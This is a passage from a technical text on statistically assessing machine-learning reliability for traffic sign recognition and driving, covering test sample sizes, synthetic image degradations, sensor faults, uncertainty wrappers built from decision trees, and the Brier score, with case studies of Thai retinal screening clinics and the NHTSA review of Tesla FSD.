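As a car drives past a sign, its camera takes many similar pictures of it. The organisers of the benchmark kept 30 per sign, evenly spaced over the approach, and the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Dataset* page confirms that each physical sign occurs only once in the data. The 12,630 test images therefore show 421 signs. The organisers also put all images of a sign into the same subset, so that no recogniser would be tested on a sign it had been trained on. They could not tell whether some earlier studies had done the same.

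This separation does not make the test images independent of each other. A single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the committee's errors. The camera had overexposed about half of the pictures of this sign so badly that the yellow centre was mostly lost, and the committee failed on those. If the test drivers had taken another street, none of these errors would have occurred.

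Statisticians correct for this with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information. For *n* images in groups of *m*, it is approximately

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *ρ* measures how strongly failures cluster. It is 0 if images of the same sign fail independently and 1 if they always fail or succeed together. The table applies the formula to the benchmark and scales down the 68 errors in the same proportion.

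| Correlation *ρ* | Effective number of images | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,630 | 0.66% |
| 0.1 | 3,238 | 0.80% |
| 0.3 | 1,302 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 815 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 421 | 1.6% |

The right-of-way sign alone allows a rough estimate of the correlation. It accounts for at least 11 errors based on its share of the total, or 15 if exactly half of its images failed. Pairs of failures within this sign are enough to produce a correlation between 0.05 and 0.1, and any clustering among the other errors would raise it. The upper limit is therefore more likely to be at least 0.8% than 0.66%. Signs on the same drive also share weather and camera settings, which the formula does not include.

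Counting each approach to a sign as one case is safer and matches how a car uses the recogniser. The benchmark then has 421 cases, and even a result with no failures would only support an upper limit of 0.71% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. To claim a limit of 0.2%, testers would need 1,497 signs without a failure, nearly as many as the 1,728 in the whole dataset, including the training images. The evidence for a single class of sign is weaker still, because the test set averages about ten signs per class, and ten approaches without a failure only support a limit of 26%.

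### Failures too rare to test for

A team can find 1,497 stop signs for a test, but it cannot show by driving alone that a car rarely kills anyone. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier studies of self-driving cars that set targets relative to human drivers, from the same number of deaths per mile to a hundred times fewer.

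Suppose that human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a round figure close to the American rate. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, by the zero-failure rule and at 95% confidence, that it is no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years. They would need 30 billion miles without a death, and nearly 1,400 years, to show that they are a hundred times safer. Both figures assume that the software stays the same throughout. Strictly, an update means starting again, unless the developers can show that the old miles still count.

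Larger fleets shorten the wait, but most developers still cannot reach the second target before they release a car. They can reduce the testing needed by combining the test results with other knowledge. In Bayesian statistics, testers express what they already know as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the failure rate, and update it with each result. In a simple version, if the prior counts as 1,000 failure-free cases, testers need 497 new failure-free cases instead of 1,497 to claim a failure rate below 0.002 at 95% probability. The prior then supplies two thirds of the evidence, so anyone who doubts it has no reason to accept the claim.

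An earlier paper, which shares some authors with the 2021 paper, extended one of the mileage studies in this Bayesian way without specifying where the prior knowledge should come from. The 2021 paper tries to obtain that knowledge by testing the learned model itself in great detail.

### Weighting regions of the input space by use

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, published the first version of the method, and Dong and colleagues extended it to larger problems. It relies on an *operational profile*, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. The researchers divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and calculate

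probability of misclassification = Σ *wᵢ* × *eᵢ*,

where *wᵢ* is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and *eᵢ* is the probability that the model gets an input from that cell wrong. This is the earlier calculation for danger and mandatory signs on a much finer scale.

In their main example, each input is a point in a square and belongs to one of two classes. The closest points of different classes are 0.004013 apart, so the researchers divide the square into 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004 and assume that every point in a cell has the same correct label. They estimate *wᵢ* from the density of the collected data around the cell, and *eᵢ* by drawing random points within the cell and counting the model's mistakes.

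To recognise a mistake, they need the correct label for the cell. If all the data in the cell have the same label, they use that label. If the cell is empty, they use the label the model predicts most often there. If the cell contains data with conflicting labels, they assume the model always fails there.

Dong and colleagues tried this on three such sets of points:

| Data | Ordinary test error | Average over all cells | Weighted by use |
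|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

Weighting the cells by use raises the error estimate in the main example because the model makes most of its mistakes near the border between the classes, where inputs are also most common. An unweighted average over all cells does not account for how common the inputs in each cell are.

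The gap between the first and last columns is troubling, however. If the data follow the operational profile, as the method assumes, the ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate of the same probability. Yet it is almost four times as high as the average over cells in the main example and almost ten times as high for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues attribute the low average to a robust model, one whose answers rarely change when the input changes slightly. Empty cells could also explain it. If the model is wrong throughout an empty cell, its wrong answer wins the vote and is taken as the correct label, so the cell counts as free of errors. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which fits the larger gap for those data. The researchers acknowledge that voting fails in such regions and suggest paying people to label them.

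Their confidence limits are also narrower than the evidence supports. For the main example they report an upper limit of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. Their formula gives this limit only if 0.000004, which they list as the variance, is the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the limit is about 0.88%, still less than half the test error.

Images need a different procedure, because a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, which gives far too many cells to search. Dong and colleagues use a second neural network to compress each picture to eight numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test the model only in small neighbourhoods around a sample of the collected pictures. Mistakes within a neighbourhood can be very rare, and simple random sampling would need about a million tries to find a one-in-a-million mistake.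 They therefore split the search into stages. About one sample in ten passes each stage, so six stages reach one in a million. This needs much less computing, but the result covers only the neighbourhoods of pictures that have already been collected.

One of their trials used a small wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which a model also learns from images altered to mislead it. Adversarial training had improved the estimated reliability of a simulated underwater vehicle. On the robot, it reduced the average precision, a standard score for finding and naming objects, from 0.98 to about 0.81, a loss that measuring robustness alone would not have revealed. The researchers warn that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness.

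The method also assumes that inputs are spread evenly within each cell and that errors in the estimates are independent, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify. However, it can use unlabelled data. For example, a manufacturer could record which inputs its cars receive in a new region and recalculate the weights without labelling the pictures, as long as the earlier error estimates cover the same kinds of input.

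The binomial limit assumes that the test cases are independent, representative and correctly labelled, but it assumes nothing about cells or about how the model behaves between test points. For failure rates around 0.2%, it is a good candidate for a method that is as rigorous as Dong and colleagues' own but has weaker assumptions, although they doubt that such a method is possible.

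## Measuring the effect of poor inputs and sensor faults

A statistical test gives an upper limit on the model's error rate across the whole scope. To adjust this limit for a single image, developers have to know how the error rate changes as the input gets worse. They list the ways the input can degrade, choose a way to measure each one that the car can also use while driving, and test the model at several levels of severity.

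### Choosing what to degrade and how to measure it

Jöckel and Kläs (2019), in *Increasing Trust in Data-Driven Model Validation*, sort the defects that affect traffic sign recognition by where they arise. The sign may be bent, faded, dirty or covered in stickers. Rain, haze, shadow or a branch may obscure it, and the camera may have a steamed-up lens or be out of focus. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021), a case study on the same German benchmark, also considers worn-out sensors. It shifts and rotates images too, because the software that prepares them for the recogniser can make mistakes.

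Most of these defects have a measure that works both in a test and on the road:

| Degradation | How testers can grade it | What the car can check |
|---|---|---|
| Rain or fog | Rainfall in mm per hour, visibility in metres | Rain sensor, weather broadcast |
| Darkness or low sun | Brightness, share of overexposed pixels | Brightness sensor, position of the sun |
| Motion blur | Length of the blur in pixels | Speed and exposure time |
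| Dirt or condensation on the lens | Share of the image covered, opacity | Patches that stay still while the scene moves |
| Dead pixels | Number and position | Pixels that never change |
| Stuck reading | Time since the last real change | Timestamp, comparison with related sensors |
| Missing reading | Length and frequency of the gaps | Error code or timeout |
| Delay | Milliseconds | Timestamp against the car's clock |
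| Miscalibration | Size of the offset | Comparison with a second sensor |

Measures of input quality are more useful in physical units. If testers grade fog by visibility in metres, a car that can estimate visibility can look up the error rate that applies. It could not tell which level applied if they graded fog on a scale from one to five. Delay is also easier to interpret as distance, since a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres during a 200-millisecond wait for an image. When Kläs wrote his overview, developers could not simply take such measures from a standard. He pointed out that standards such as ISO/IEC 25012 described data quality from the viewpoint of a human decision maker and offered little for images or text.

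Degrading the same scene step by step helps to show whether a condition causes errors. The dataset in *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019) does this with rain, snow, haze and noise. If the recogniser reads a sign without rain and misses it with rain, the rain must be the cause. Photographs of different scenes in different weather don't support this conclusion, because the rainy ones may also show smaller or more distant signs.

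Tests need several levels of severity because errors often rise suddenly. Suppose a recogniser misses 0.1% of signs through a clean lens, 0.3% when dirt covers a quarter of the image and 9% when it covers half. A team that tested only the quarter-covered lens would conclude that dirt is nearly harmless. A team that tested both would also see that it should add levels between them, because it matters whether errors start to rise sharply at 30% coverage or at 45%.

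A model's accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to its accuracy on degraded ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to a large collection of everyday photographs. On the clean photographs, the ResNet-50 network had an error rate of 23.9%, against 43.5% for the older AlexNet, so it made about 45% fewer errors. On the corrupted photographs, it made only about 23% fewer errors, averaged over the kinds of corruption. Both networks are now old, but anyone who had chosen ResNet-50 for use in bad weather because of its score on clean images would have expected too much of it.

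Camera faults can be tested in the same way. In *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, Atif and colleagues add the effects of camera failures to images of traffic signs. The failures cover the lens, the filter that separates colours, the image sensor and the processor that turns the sensor's signal into a picture. They then compare recognisers trained only on the original images with others also trained on the altered ones. This design is useful because it separates how much damage a fault does from how much of that damage more training can repair.

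### Missing readings and false ones

A sensor that stops responding is easier to deal with than one that keeps sending wrong values, because the car detects a timeout or an error code and can stop relying on that input. A thermometer that is stuck at 8 °C, or one that always reads two degrees too high, produces values that look normal, so the car has to compare readings over time or with another sensor. For instance, it could flag a possible fault if the thermometer reading has not changed by a tenth of a degree during a two-hour drive into the mountains.

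Software can make a fault harder to handle by filling in missing values. Programmers often use the last good value or an average, because many models cannot run with an empty input. *Handling imperfection* (Hagn, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025), a classification of methods for learning from defective data, observes that this can replace missing data with inaccurate data. If the software passes on only the filled-in number, every later component will treat it as a measurement. The software should also flag the value as an estimate and pass on the time of the last real reading.

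Testers have to inject faults at the sensor as well as at the model's input. Deleting the temperature from the model's input may show that the model handles missing values well. But when the sensor's cable breaks in a car, the model might never receive a missing value, because software between the sensor and the model keeps repeating 8 °C.

### One sample to learn the effect, another to estimate the risk

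Heavy rain, like snow, is rare in a representative sample. Suppose that 90% of approaches to stop signs happen in dry weather, 9% in light rain and 1% in heavy rain, and that the recogniser misses 0.1%, 0.5% and 4% of signs in these conditions, respectively. A representative sample of 10,000 approaches will include about 100 in heavy rain, and the recogniser will miss about four of those signs. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate in heavy rain is then 1.1% to 9.9%, which is too wide to be of much use.

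The remedy is to over-represent bad weather on purpose. With 1,000 approaches in heavy rain and 40 misses, the range narrows to between 2.9% and 5.4%. But a sample with equal numbers of dry, lightly rainy and very rainy approaches has an overall miss rate of about 1.5%, whereas the real rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 4% = 0.175%.

A team that used the 1.5% as its estimate of the risk on the road would overstate that risk almost ninefold. To estimate it, the team needs a second sample in which each condition is as common as it is on the road.

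Developers who know the true shares can instead weight the results of the enriched sample, as the formula does, but this becomes impractical with many conditions. Nine kinds of degradation, each absent or at a low, medium or high intensity, can combine in 4⁹ = 262,144 ways, and nobody knows the share of each. A representative sample contains the combinations in roughly the right proportions without anyone having to list them. It also provides fresh data for checking what the team learned from the enriched sample, such as a decision tree that groups inputs by their quality factors. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) divides its data this way, with 409,440 training images at three fixed intensities and realistic weather settings in the other data.

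### Drawing realistic combinations from weather and map records

A team without a large fleet will struggle to collect either sample, and most public datasets are too clean. Jöckel and Kläs designed their framework for this situation. It adds defects to existing photographs of signs, in combinations that could occur on public roads in Germany.

The developers first draw a graph of which factors influence each other. The date and time influence the weather and the light. The location determines the type of road, and the road type and time together affect the traffic and the car's speed. Speed and wind direction determine the slant of the raindrops in the image. The developers then attach probabilities to these links, using historical records from the German weather service and maps from OpenStreetMap. Where no records exist, as for the amount of dirt on signs, they rely on expert judgement.

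To produce one test image, the software draws a time from statistics on when people drive, then a place from traffic data for that time, and then the weather for that place and time. It uses these to work out which defects are present and how strong they are. It then adds the defects to a photograph it has not used before.

Drawing all the defects from one situation keeps their combinations plausible. Suppose the lens is steamed up on 2% of approaches and 30% of approaches are in the dark. If steaming and darkness were unrelated, they would coincide on 0.6% of approaches. But lenses may steam up mostly on cold nights, so the true figure could be 1.5%. A framework that drew the defects separately would then produce far too few of these difficult images.

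Defects also change each other's appearance, so the framework adds dirt on the sign first, then darkness or weather, and finally camera faults. Dirt stops the sign's coating from reflecting the headlights, so a dirty sign has to look darker at night than a clean one. Steam on the lens normally brightens a picture, but less so in the dark. *Safe Traffic Sign Recognition through Data Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicles Software* (Jöckel, Kläs and Martínez-Fernández, 2019) describes how the software adds seven defects. One layer determines how strongly each pixel is affected and another determines its new colour, and the software blends both with the photograph. It generates new rain streaks and dirt patterns for every image.

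The framework also records what the car's other sensors would have reported, including their errors. For example, it imitates GPS by shifting the true position by a random amount with a standard error of 8 metres. If the developers instead linked error rates to the exact rainfall in the simulation, their results would look better than any car could achieve, because a car has only the reading of its rain sensor.

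### How well synthetic rain stands for real rain

Jöckel and Kläs reported that their images looked authentic, but a person's impression is weak evidence of how a neural network will respond to them. They left the decisive test, comparing the effects of added and natural defects, for future work. They also had not yet established which software setting corresponds to a given amount of rain, such as 4 mm. In one published example, the picture labelled "light rain" represents 11.1 mm per hour, which meteorologists would generally call heavy. If a team took its rainfall figures from weather records and the software rendered 11 mm per hour as drizzle, the team would underestimate the risk in rain.

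To test whether synthetic rain is as difficult for a sign recogniser as real rain, a team could photograph 1,000 signs on a dry day and again in rain of a known intensity, add synthetic rain of the same intensity to the dry pictures, and run the recogniser on all three sets. If it misses 2 signs in the dry pictures, 15 in synthetic rain and 40 in real rain, the synthetic rain is too easy. Even if the totals agreed, the team should check whether the recogniser misses the same signs, since different kinds of difficulty can produce the same number of errors by chance. The result would hold only for that recogniser, and the team would have to repeat at least part of the comparison after retraining it.

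Training a model on synthetic defects can invalidate a test that also uses synthetic defects. Jöckel and Seifert, in an article for Fraunhofer IESE, warn that if the software draws the same rain streaks on every image, a model may learn their pattern. A model that has learned to ignore this artificial rain will do very well on test images from the same software, but no better than before on the road. Varying the streaks helps, but it is safer to reserve real photographs, or at least images from different software, for the test.

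They also tried to produce the same effects with ChatGPT 4o. It produced acceptable rain and haze and even varied the slant of the drops. For darkness, it dimmed the whole picture, although headlights should make the sign stand out. When asked for dirt or steam, it made no visible change. Newer image generators may well do better than this 2024 model. But a generator is itself a data-driven model whose developers cannot fully control its output, so a team has to check the pictures before relying on them, which reduces the effort saved. Fully simulated scenes, such as those of *Synset Signset Germany*, give more control and can include situations too dangerous to photograph, but they lack the natural variety of real pictures.

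Even real photographs can be a poor test of how glare affects a model. *GLARE*, a dataset from 2023, is meant for testing the recognition of traffic signs in sun glare. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of road datasets, found that the glare in GLARE's pictures is mostly in the sky and not on the signs, so it would hardly affect a recogniser that receives only the cropped sign. The survey also found that the boxes around one sign differed across three consecutive frames while the car stood still. Testers should measure glare on the sign itself before they count a picture as evidence about glare.

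Synthetic defects are better for finding weaknesses and comparing levels of severity than for estimating a failure rate, unless a team has matched them against real defects.

### Measurement error in numerical input

Developers can take a more direct approach with numbers from calibrated sensors. If the manufacturer states how large a sensor's errors usually are, developers can calculate how far these errors will shift the model's output, a method called *forward propagation*. Kläs considered it suitable for structured data whose errors follow a known distribution, which rules out most camera images.

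Suppose a learned model predicts a car's braking distance from its speed, the slope of the road and the temperature of the road surface. At 50 km/h on a level road at 1 °C, it predicts 14 metres. The developers change one input at a time and find that an extra 1 km/h adds 0.6 metres and that one percentage point of downhill slope adds 0.2 metres. If small errors have proportional effects and are independent of each other, the variance of the output is approximately

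σ² ≈ Σ (*sᵢ* × *σᵢ*)²,

where *sᵢ* is the change in the output per unit of input *i*, and *σᵢ* is the standard error of that input. With standard errors of 1 km/h for speed and one percentage point for slope, this gives σ = √(0.6² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.63 metres. Nearly all of it comes from the speed sensor, so a better slope sensor would be a waste of money.

The formula does not work for temperature. A change from 1.0 °C to 1.1 °C does not affect the prediction, so the formula assigns temperature no effect. Below 0 °C, however, the model predicts 70 metres to account for ice. If the thermometer reads 1.0 °C and has normally distributed errors with a standard error of 1 °C, there is a 16% chance that the true temperature is below freezing.

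Developers can handle this with *Monte Carlo simulation*. They draw, say, 10,000 sets of plausible true values around the readings and run the model on each. About 8,400 of the predictions will be close to 14 metres and about 1,600 close to 70. The car can then allow for a chance of about 16% that it will need five times the distance. This estimate is valid only if nothing else is known about the temperature, and on a July afternoon it would be far too high.

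The same approach covers some other defects. Researchers commonly model a noisy value as a normal distribution around the reading, an outdated value as a distribution that depends on its age, and a missing value as a distribution estimated from the rest of the data (Krapf, 2026, *Modeling and Addressing Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*). So if the thermometer fails, the simulation can draw from past temperatures for that place and season instead of inserting a single average. This works only if the thermometer's failures are unrelated to the temperature. If it tends to fail in hard frost, the simulation will underestimate the chance of ice.

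Forward propagation leaves out two sources of error. The first is any miscalibration that the manufacturer's figure leaves out, which averaging a hundred readings would not remove. The second is the model's own error, which can make the predicted distance wrong even when the readings are perfect. Developers can account for this second error by adding an error rate from testing, but only if the test used accurate readings. Otherwise they would count the sensors' noise twice.

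### Unusable photographs in Thai clinics

Poor input can also make a system impractical without causing wrong answers. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reports on a Google system used in 11 clinics in Thailand. The system examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and rejects those of poor quality. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%). Nurses often had to take photographs in rooms that they could not darken properly. Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse thought the photograph was readable.

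The refusals were a safety feature, since the system gave no result rather than an unreliable one. But any accuracy figure from the accepted photographs leaves out the rejected ones, about a fifth of the total, which may well differ in medically important ways. For instance, cataracts cloud retinal photographs and are more common in people with diabetes. A test set of good photographs could not reveal the refusal rate, but a trial in the clinics' own rooms, with their own staff, would have done so before the launch.

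### Reduced visibility on American roads

Tesla's driver assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies only on cameras to sense the road, and the driver must supervise it. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a system meant to detect when the cameras' visibility becomes too poor. Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating whether this system works.

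NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine relevant crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024. By the company's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage of investigation. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

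The defect is still only an allegation, and nine crashes do not give an error rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles the software has driven in glare or fog. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, so the count may also be too low. A manufacturer will struggle to measure the effect of poor visibility if it does not record the visibility at the time of each crash.

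The agency has since asked for something close to a severity test. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with fog density or visibility range where Tesla has those figures. It also asks how long the system takes to detect that its view is obscured, how soon it then alerts the driver, and which conditions it cannot detect. Tesla must report the miles driven each month with and without FSD, but NHTSA does not ask for a breakdown of that mileage by visibility, which would be needed to calculate a crash rate for fog.

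When a Tesla hit a parked police car in California on 13 October 2026, the agency's investigation was still under way, according to *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026). The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that the software was active or that poor visibility played any part.

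## Estimating the uncertainty of a single output during operation

*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced an uncertainty wrapper, which measures the recogniser's operating conditions and looks up how often the recogniser was wrong under similar conditions in a test. Developers can put a wrapper around a model bought from a supplier because they do not need to know how the model works inside.

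### The parts of a wrapper

A wrapper contains a *quality model*, which turns sensor signals into quality factors such as millimetres of rain per hour. It also contains a *quality impact model*, which turns those factors into a probability of error. In the Fraunhofer group's work, the quality impact model is a decision tree, which sorts inputs into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions. Two other parts check whether the car is within its intended scope, and a final step combines the results.

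Kläs and Jöckel's *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* gives an example of three images in which the recogniser reports a 50 km/h sign. At 99.99% confidence, the uncertainty is below 0.2% for a dry road in Mannheim and below 1.7% at the same place with 7 mm of rain per hour. For an image from New York, the wrapper gives only "below 100%", because it assumes that the recogniser always fails outside Germany.

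The rain reading can come from a sensor that the recogniser does not use, or from a second neural network trained to detect rain in images. This second network will make mistakes, but they do little harm if the developers also use its readings to build and calibrate the wrapper. The "dry" group then consists of images in which the network detects no rain, so the group's error rate includes wet images that it misclassified as dry.

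### Growing the tree

To build the quality impact model, developers run the recogniser on a training set that contains plenty of bad conditions. For each case they record the quality factors and whether the recogniser was right. An algorithm called CART then repeatedly splits the cases in two. For each split it chooses the question, such as "more than 2 mm of rain per hour?", that best separates the recogniser's right answers from its wrong ones.

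One way to score a question is with the *Gini impurity*. For a group with error rate *e*, it equals 2*e*(1 − *e*), which is zero if the recogniser is always right or always wrong and highest if it is right half the time.

Suppose the recogniser misses 3% of the stop signs in a training set of 10,000 approaches, so the impurity is 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0582. Splitting the set at 2 mm of rain gives two halves with miss rates of 1% and 5%, whose average impurity is 0.0574. Splitting it into day and night gives halves with miss rates of 2.5% and 3.5%, whose average impurity is 0.05815. The algorithm therefore splits on rain first, then repeats the search within each half.

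The error rates in the finished tree are not yet usable. Rain is far more common in the training set than on German roads, and the algorithm chose thresholds that worked well on the training cases partly by luck. So the developers keep the tree's questions, discard its error rates and count the errors again on a new, representative *calibration set*.

### A small tree with numbers

Suppose the calibration set contains 20,000 approaches, each to a different stop sign. The tree first splits the approaches by rain. It then splits the dry or nearly dry ones by whether dirt covers more than a tenth of the lens, and the wet ones by whether it is dark. During training, the algorithm also split the wet night approaches by dirt on the lens, but only 60 calibration approaches combined rain, darkness and a dirty lens. The developers consider this too few and *prune* the tree, which means removing that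 last split and merging the two groups it created.

| Group | Approaches | Missed signs | Miss rate | Upper bound at 99.9% confidence | Excess over the best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 mm of rain, clean lens | 16,000 | 16 | 0.10% | 0.20% | – |
| Up to 2 mm of rain, dirty lens | 2,500 | 25 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.9 points |
| More than 2 mm of rain, day | 1,200 | 18 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 1.4 points |
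| More than 2 mm of rain, night | 300 | 15 | 5.0% | 10% | 4.9 points |
| All approaches | 20,000 | 74 | 0.37% | 0.52% | 0.27 points |

The upper bounds come from the Clopper-Pearson method, applied to each group separately. On the road, the wrapper reads the sensors, follows the questions to a group and reports that group's bound. Without a wrapper, the car would have to use 0.52% in all conditions, even on wet nights.

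Engineers can also read the tree and spot implausible results. If it showed the recogniser performing better with a dirty lens, they would look for a mistake in the data before trusting any of its estimates.

### Separating model fit from input quality

Each group's miss rate combines uncertainty from model fit and from data quality. The recogniser misses 1.5% of signs on wet days. If the best group represents good input, its 0.10% miss rate is an estimate of the uncertainty from model fit, and poor input adds the remaining 1.4 percentage points. On that assumption, the recogniser would have missed about one of the 18 signs it missed on wet days in good weather too, though nobody can tell which.

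The subtraction should use the observed rates, not the bounds. For wet nights the bounds differ by about 9.9 points, twice the 4.9-point difference between the observed rates, mostly because the group is small, so its bound includes a large allowance for chance. Likewise, in the example from Kläs and Jöckel, the difference between 1.7% and 0.2% need not be the effect of 7 mm of rain.

Developers should also decide in advance which group represents good input. If they choose the group with the lowest error rate after seeing the results, they will tend to choose one whose rate was low by chance, and so underestimate the error due to model fit. Any condition that the wrapper does not measure will raise the estimate. For example, the best group may include signs half hidden by branches, in which case some of its 0.10% error rate is due to poor input. The quality factor is also not always the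 cause of the excess error, since dirty lenses may be more common on country roads, where signs are harder to see for other reasons.

### What a group's bound leaves out

A bound describes the average case in a group, but cases within a group can differ a lot. Suppose the recogniser missed 9 of the 60 signs on wet nights with a dirty lens and 6 of the 240 with a clean one. Its miss rate with a dirty lens is about 15%, but after pruning the wrapper reports "below 10%" for both. The bound is valid for wet nights as a whole but too low for the most dangerous ones. Developers who suspect this can collect more data for that combination or exclude it from the scope.

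The grouping protects the estimates against some changes in use. If a fleet moves to a rainier region, more approaches fall into the wet groups, but the bounds can stay the same. This works only if the mix of cases within each group stays similar. Suppose that the 1,200 wet-day approaches included 100 in heavy rain, with 7 misses, and 1,100 in lighter rain, with 11. In a region where half of the wet approaches are in heavy rain, the miss rate would be 0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × 1% = 4%, which is above the bound of 2.9%.

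### The cost of small groups

More questions make the estimates more specific, but they leave fewer calibration cases in each group. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* uses trees of up to eight levels, with at least 200 calibration cases per group and a confidence level of 99.9%. If the model makes no mistakes at all in a group of 200, the upper bound is

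1 − 0.001^(1/200) ≈ 0.034.

A group of the minimum size therefore cannot support any claim below 3.4%, however good the model is. With 1,000 failure-free cases, the bound falls to 0.7%, and a claim of 0.2% requires 3,451 failure-free cases.

Such numbers are feasible for dry daylight but hardly for rare conditions, so a high bound for a rare group may reflect a lack of data more than a bad recogniser. Wet nights in the table show both effects, with an observed rate of 5% and a bound of 10%. Developers can distinguish the two effects by comparing these figures, but the wrapper passes only the bound to the car.

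Removing groups that have too few cases does not weaken the guarantee, provided that the developers base the decision only on the number of cases. If they also considered the errors, for instance by merging a group with a better one because its bound was high, the stated confidence would no longer hold.

### Confidence when there are many groups

Each bound at 99.9% confidence has a chance of up to 0.1% of being too low. A tree with eight levels can have 2⁸ = 256 groups. If the calibration cases are independent, the probability that all 256 bounds hold may be as low as

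0.999²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.77,

so there can be a 23% chance that at least one bound is too low. At 99% confidence per group, only 50 groups are enough to bring the probability that all the bounds hold down to about 61%.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. Averaged over repeated calibrations, at most 0.1% of the driving will take place in groups whose bounds are too low, however many groups there are, which may be enough for a claim about typical outputs. A safety argument that relies on every group's bound needs the joint probability that all the bounds hold. Such an argument is also weaker if the car acts only when the bound is low, because a group whose bound is too low by chance is more likely to meet that condition.

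The usual remedy is to divide the permitted 0.1% among the groups, which gives each of the 256 groups a confidence level of about 99.9996%. The lowest possible bound for 200 cases then rises from 3.4% to 6.0%. This is a moderate increase for a guarantee that covers the whole tree, and it is smaller for a tree with fewer groups.

### The Brier score

Researchers need a way to compare one wrapper with another, and the Fraunhofer studies use the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts. Let *uᵢ* be the estimated uncertainty of output *i*, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if the output was wrong and 0 if it was right. The Brier score is the average squared difference,

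BS = (1/*N*) Σ (*uᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²,

and lower is better. An estimate of 20% adds 0.04 to the sum if the output was right and 0.64 if it was wrong.

The score has three parts. Put all outputs with the same estimate into one group, and let *n*₍g₎ be the number of outputs in group *g*, *u*₍g₎ their shared estimate and *e*₍g₎ their observed error rate. With *e* as the overall error rate,

BS = *e*(1 − *e*) − Σ (*n*₍g₎/*N*)(*e*₍g₎ − *e*)² + Σ (*n*₍g₎/*N*)(*u*₍g₎ − *e*₍g₎)².

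The first term, the *variance*, depends only on how often the model is wrong. It equals the score from always using the overall error rate as the estimate. The second term, *resolution*, measures how much the groups' error rates differ from the average. The third term, *unreliability*, measures the gap between the estimates and the observed error rates.

The Fraunhofer papers report variance minus resolution, which they call *unspecificity*. It equals the average of *e*₍g₎(1 − *e*₍g₎), which is half the average Gini impurity, so CART reduces exactly this part of the score on the training data. The papers also report *overconfidence*, the share of unreliability that comes from groups whose estimates are below the observed rate.

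The total Brier score can mislead a safety engineer. Suppose the rates in the small tree above are exactly right. The variance is 0.00369, but the resolution is only 0.00005 because squared differences between small probabilities are tiny, even though the tree separates groups whose miss rates differ by a factor of 50. Reporting the upper bounds instead of the observed rates adds 0.00006 of unreliability, so the wrapper scores 0.00370, slightly worse than a constant estimate of 0.37%. Yet for a car on a wet night, that constant estimate is less than a tenth of the true risk. The Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, and an upper bound is an overestimate by design. Overconfidence and the bounds of the individual groups are more informative for safety.

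### Pedestrians and hard boundaries

A decision tree can give very different estimates for nearly identical inputs. Gerber and colleagues show a tree in which the estimated chance of missing a pedestrian is 16% at a distance of 11.450 metres and 43% at 11.451 metres. Each figure can be correct as an average over the inputs the tree groups together, but a millimetre makes no difference to the detector. A car that brakes according to the estimate could behave erratically near the boundary.

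One alternative is a *fuzzy decision tree*, which lets an input belong partly to several groups and averages their uncertainty estimates according to how much it belongs to each. In one of the research team's examples, a pedestrian 8.76 metres away belongs half to a group with an uncertainty of 38%, and a quarter each to groups with 8% and 24%. The estimated uncertainty is therefore 0.5 × 38% + 0.25 × 8% + 0.25 × 24% = 27%. *Soft decision trees* do something similar with S-shaped curves. A *random forest* averages the estimates of many ordinary trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data.

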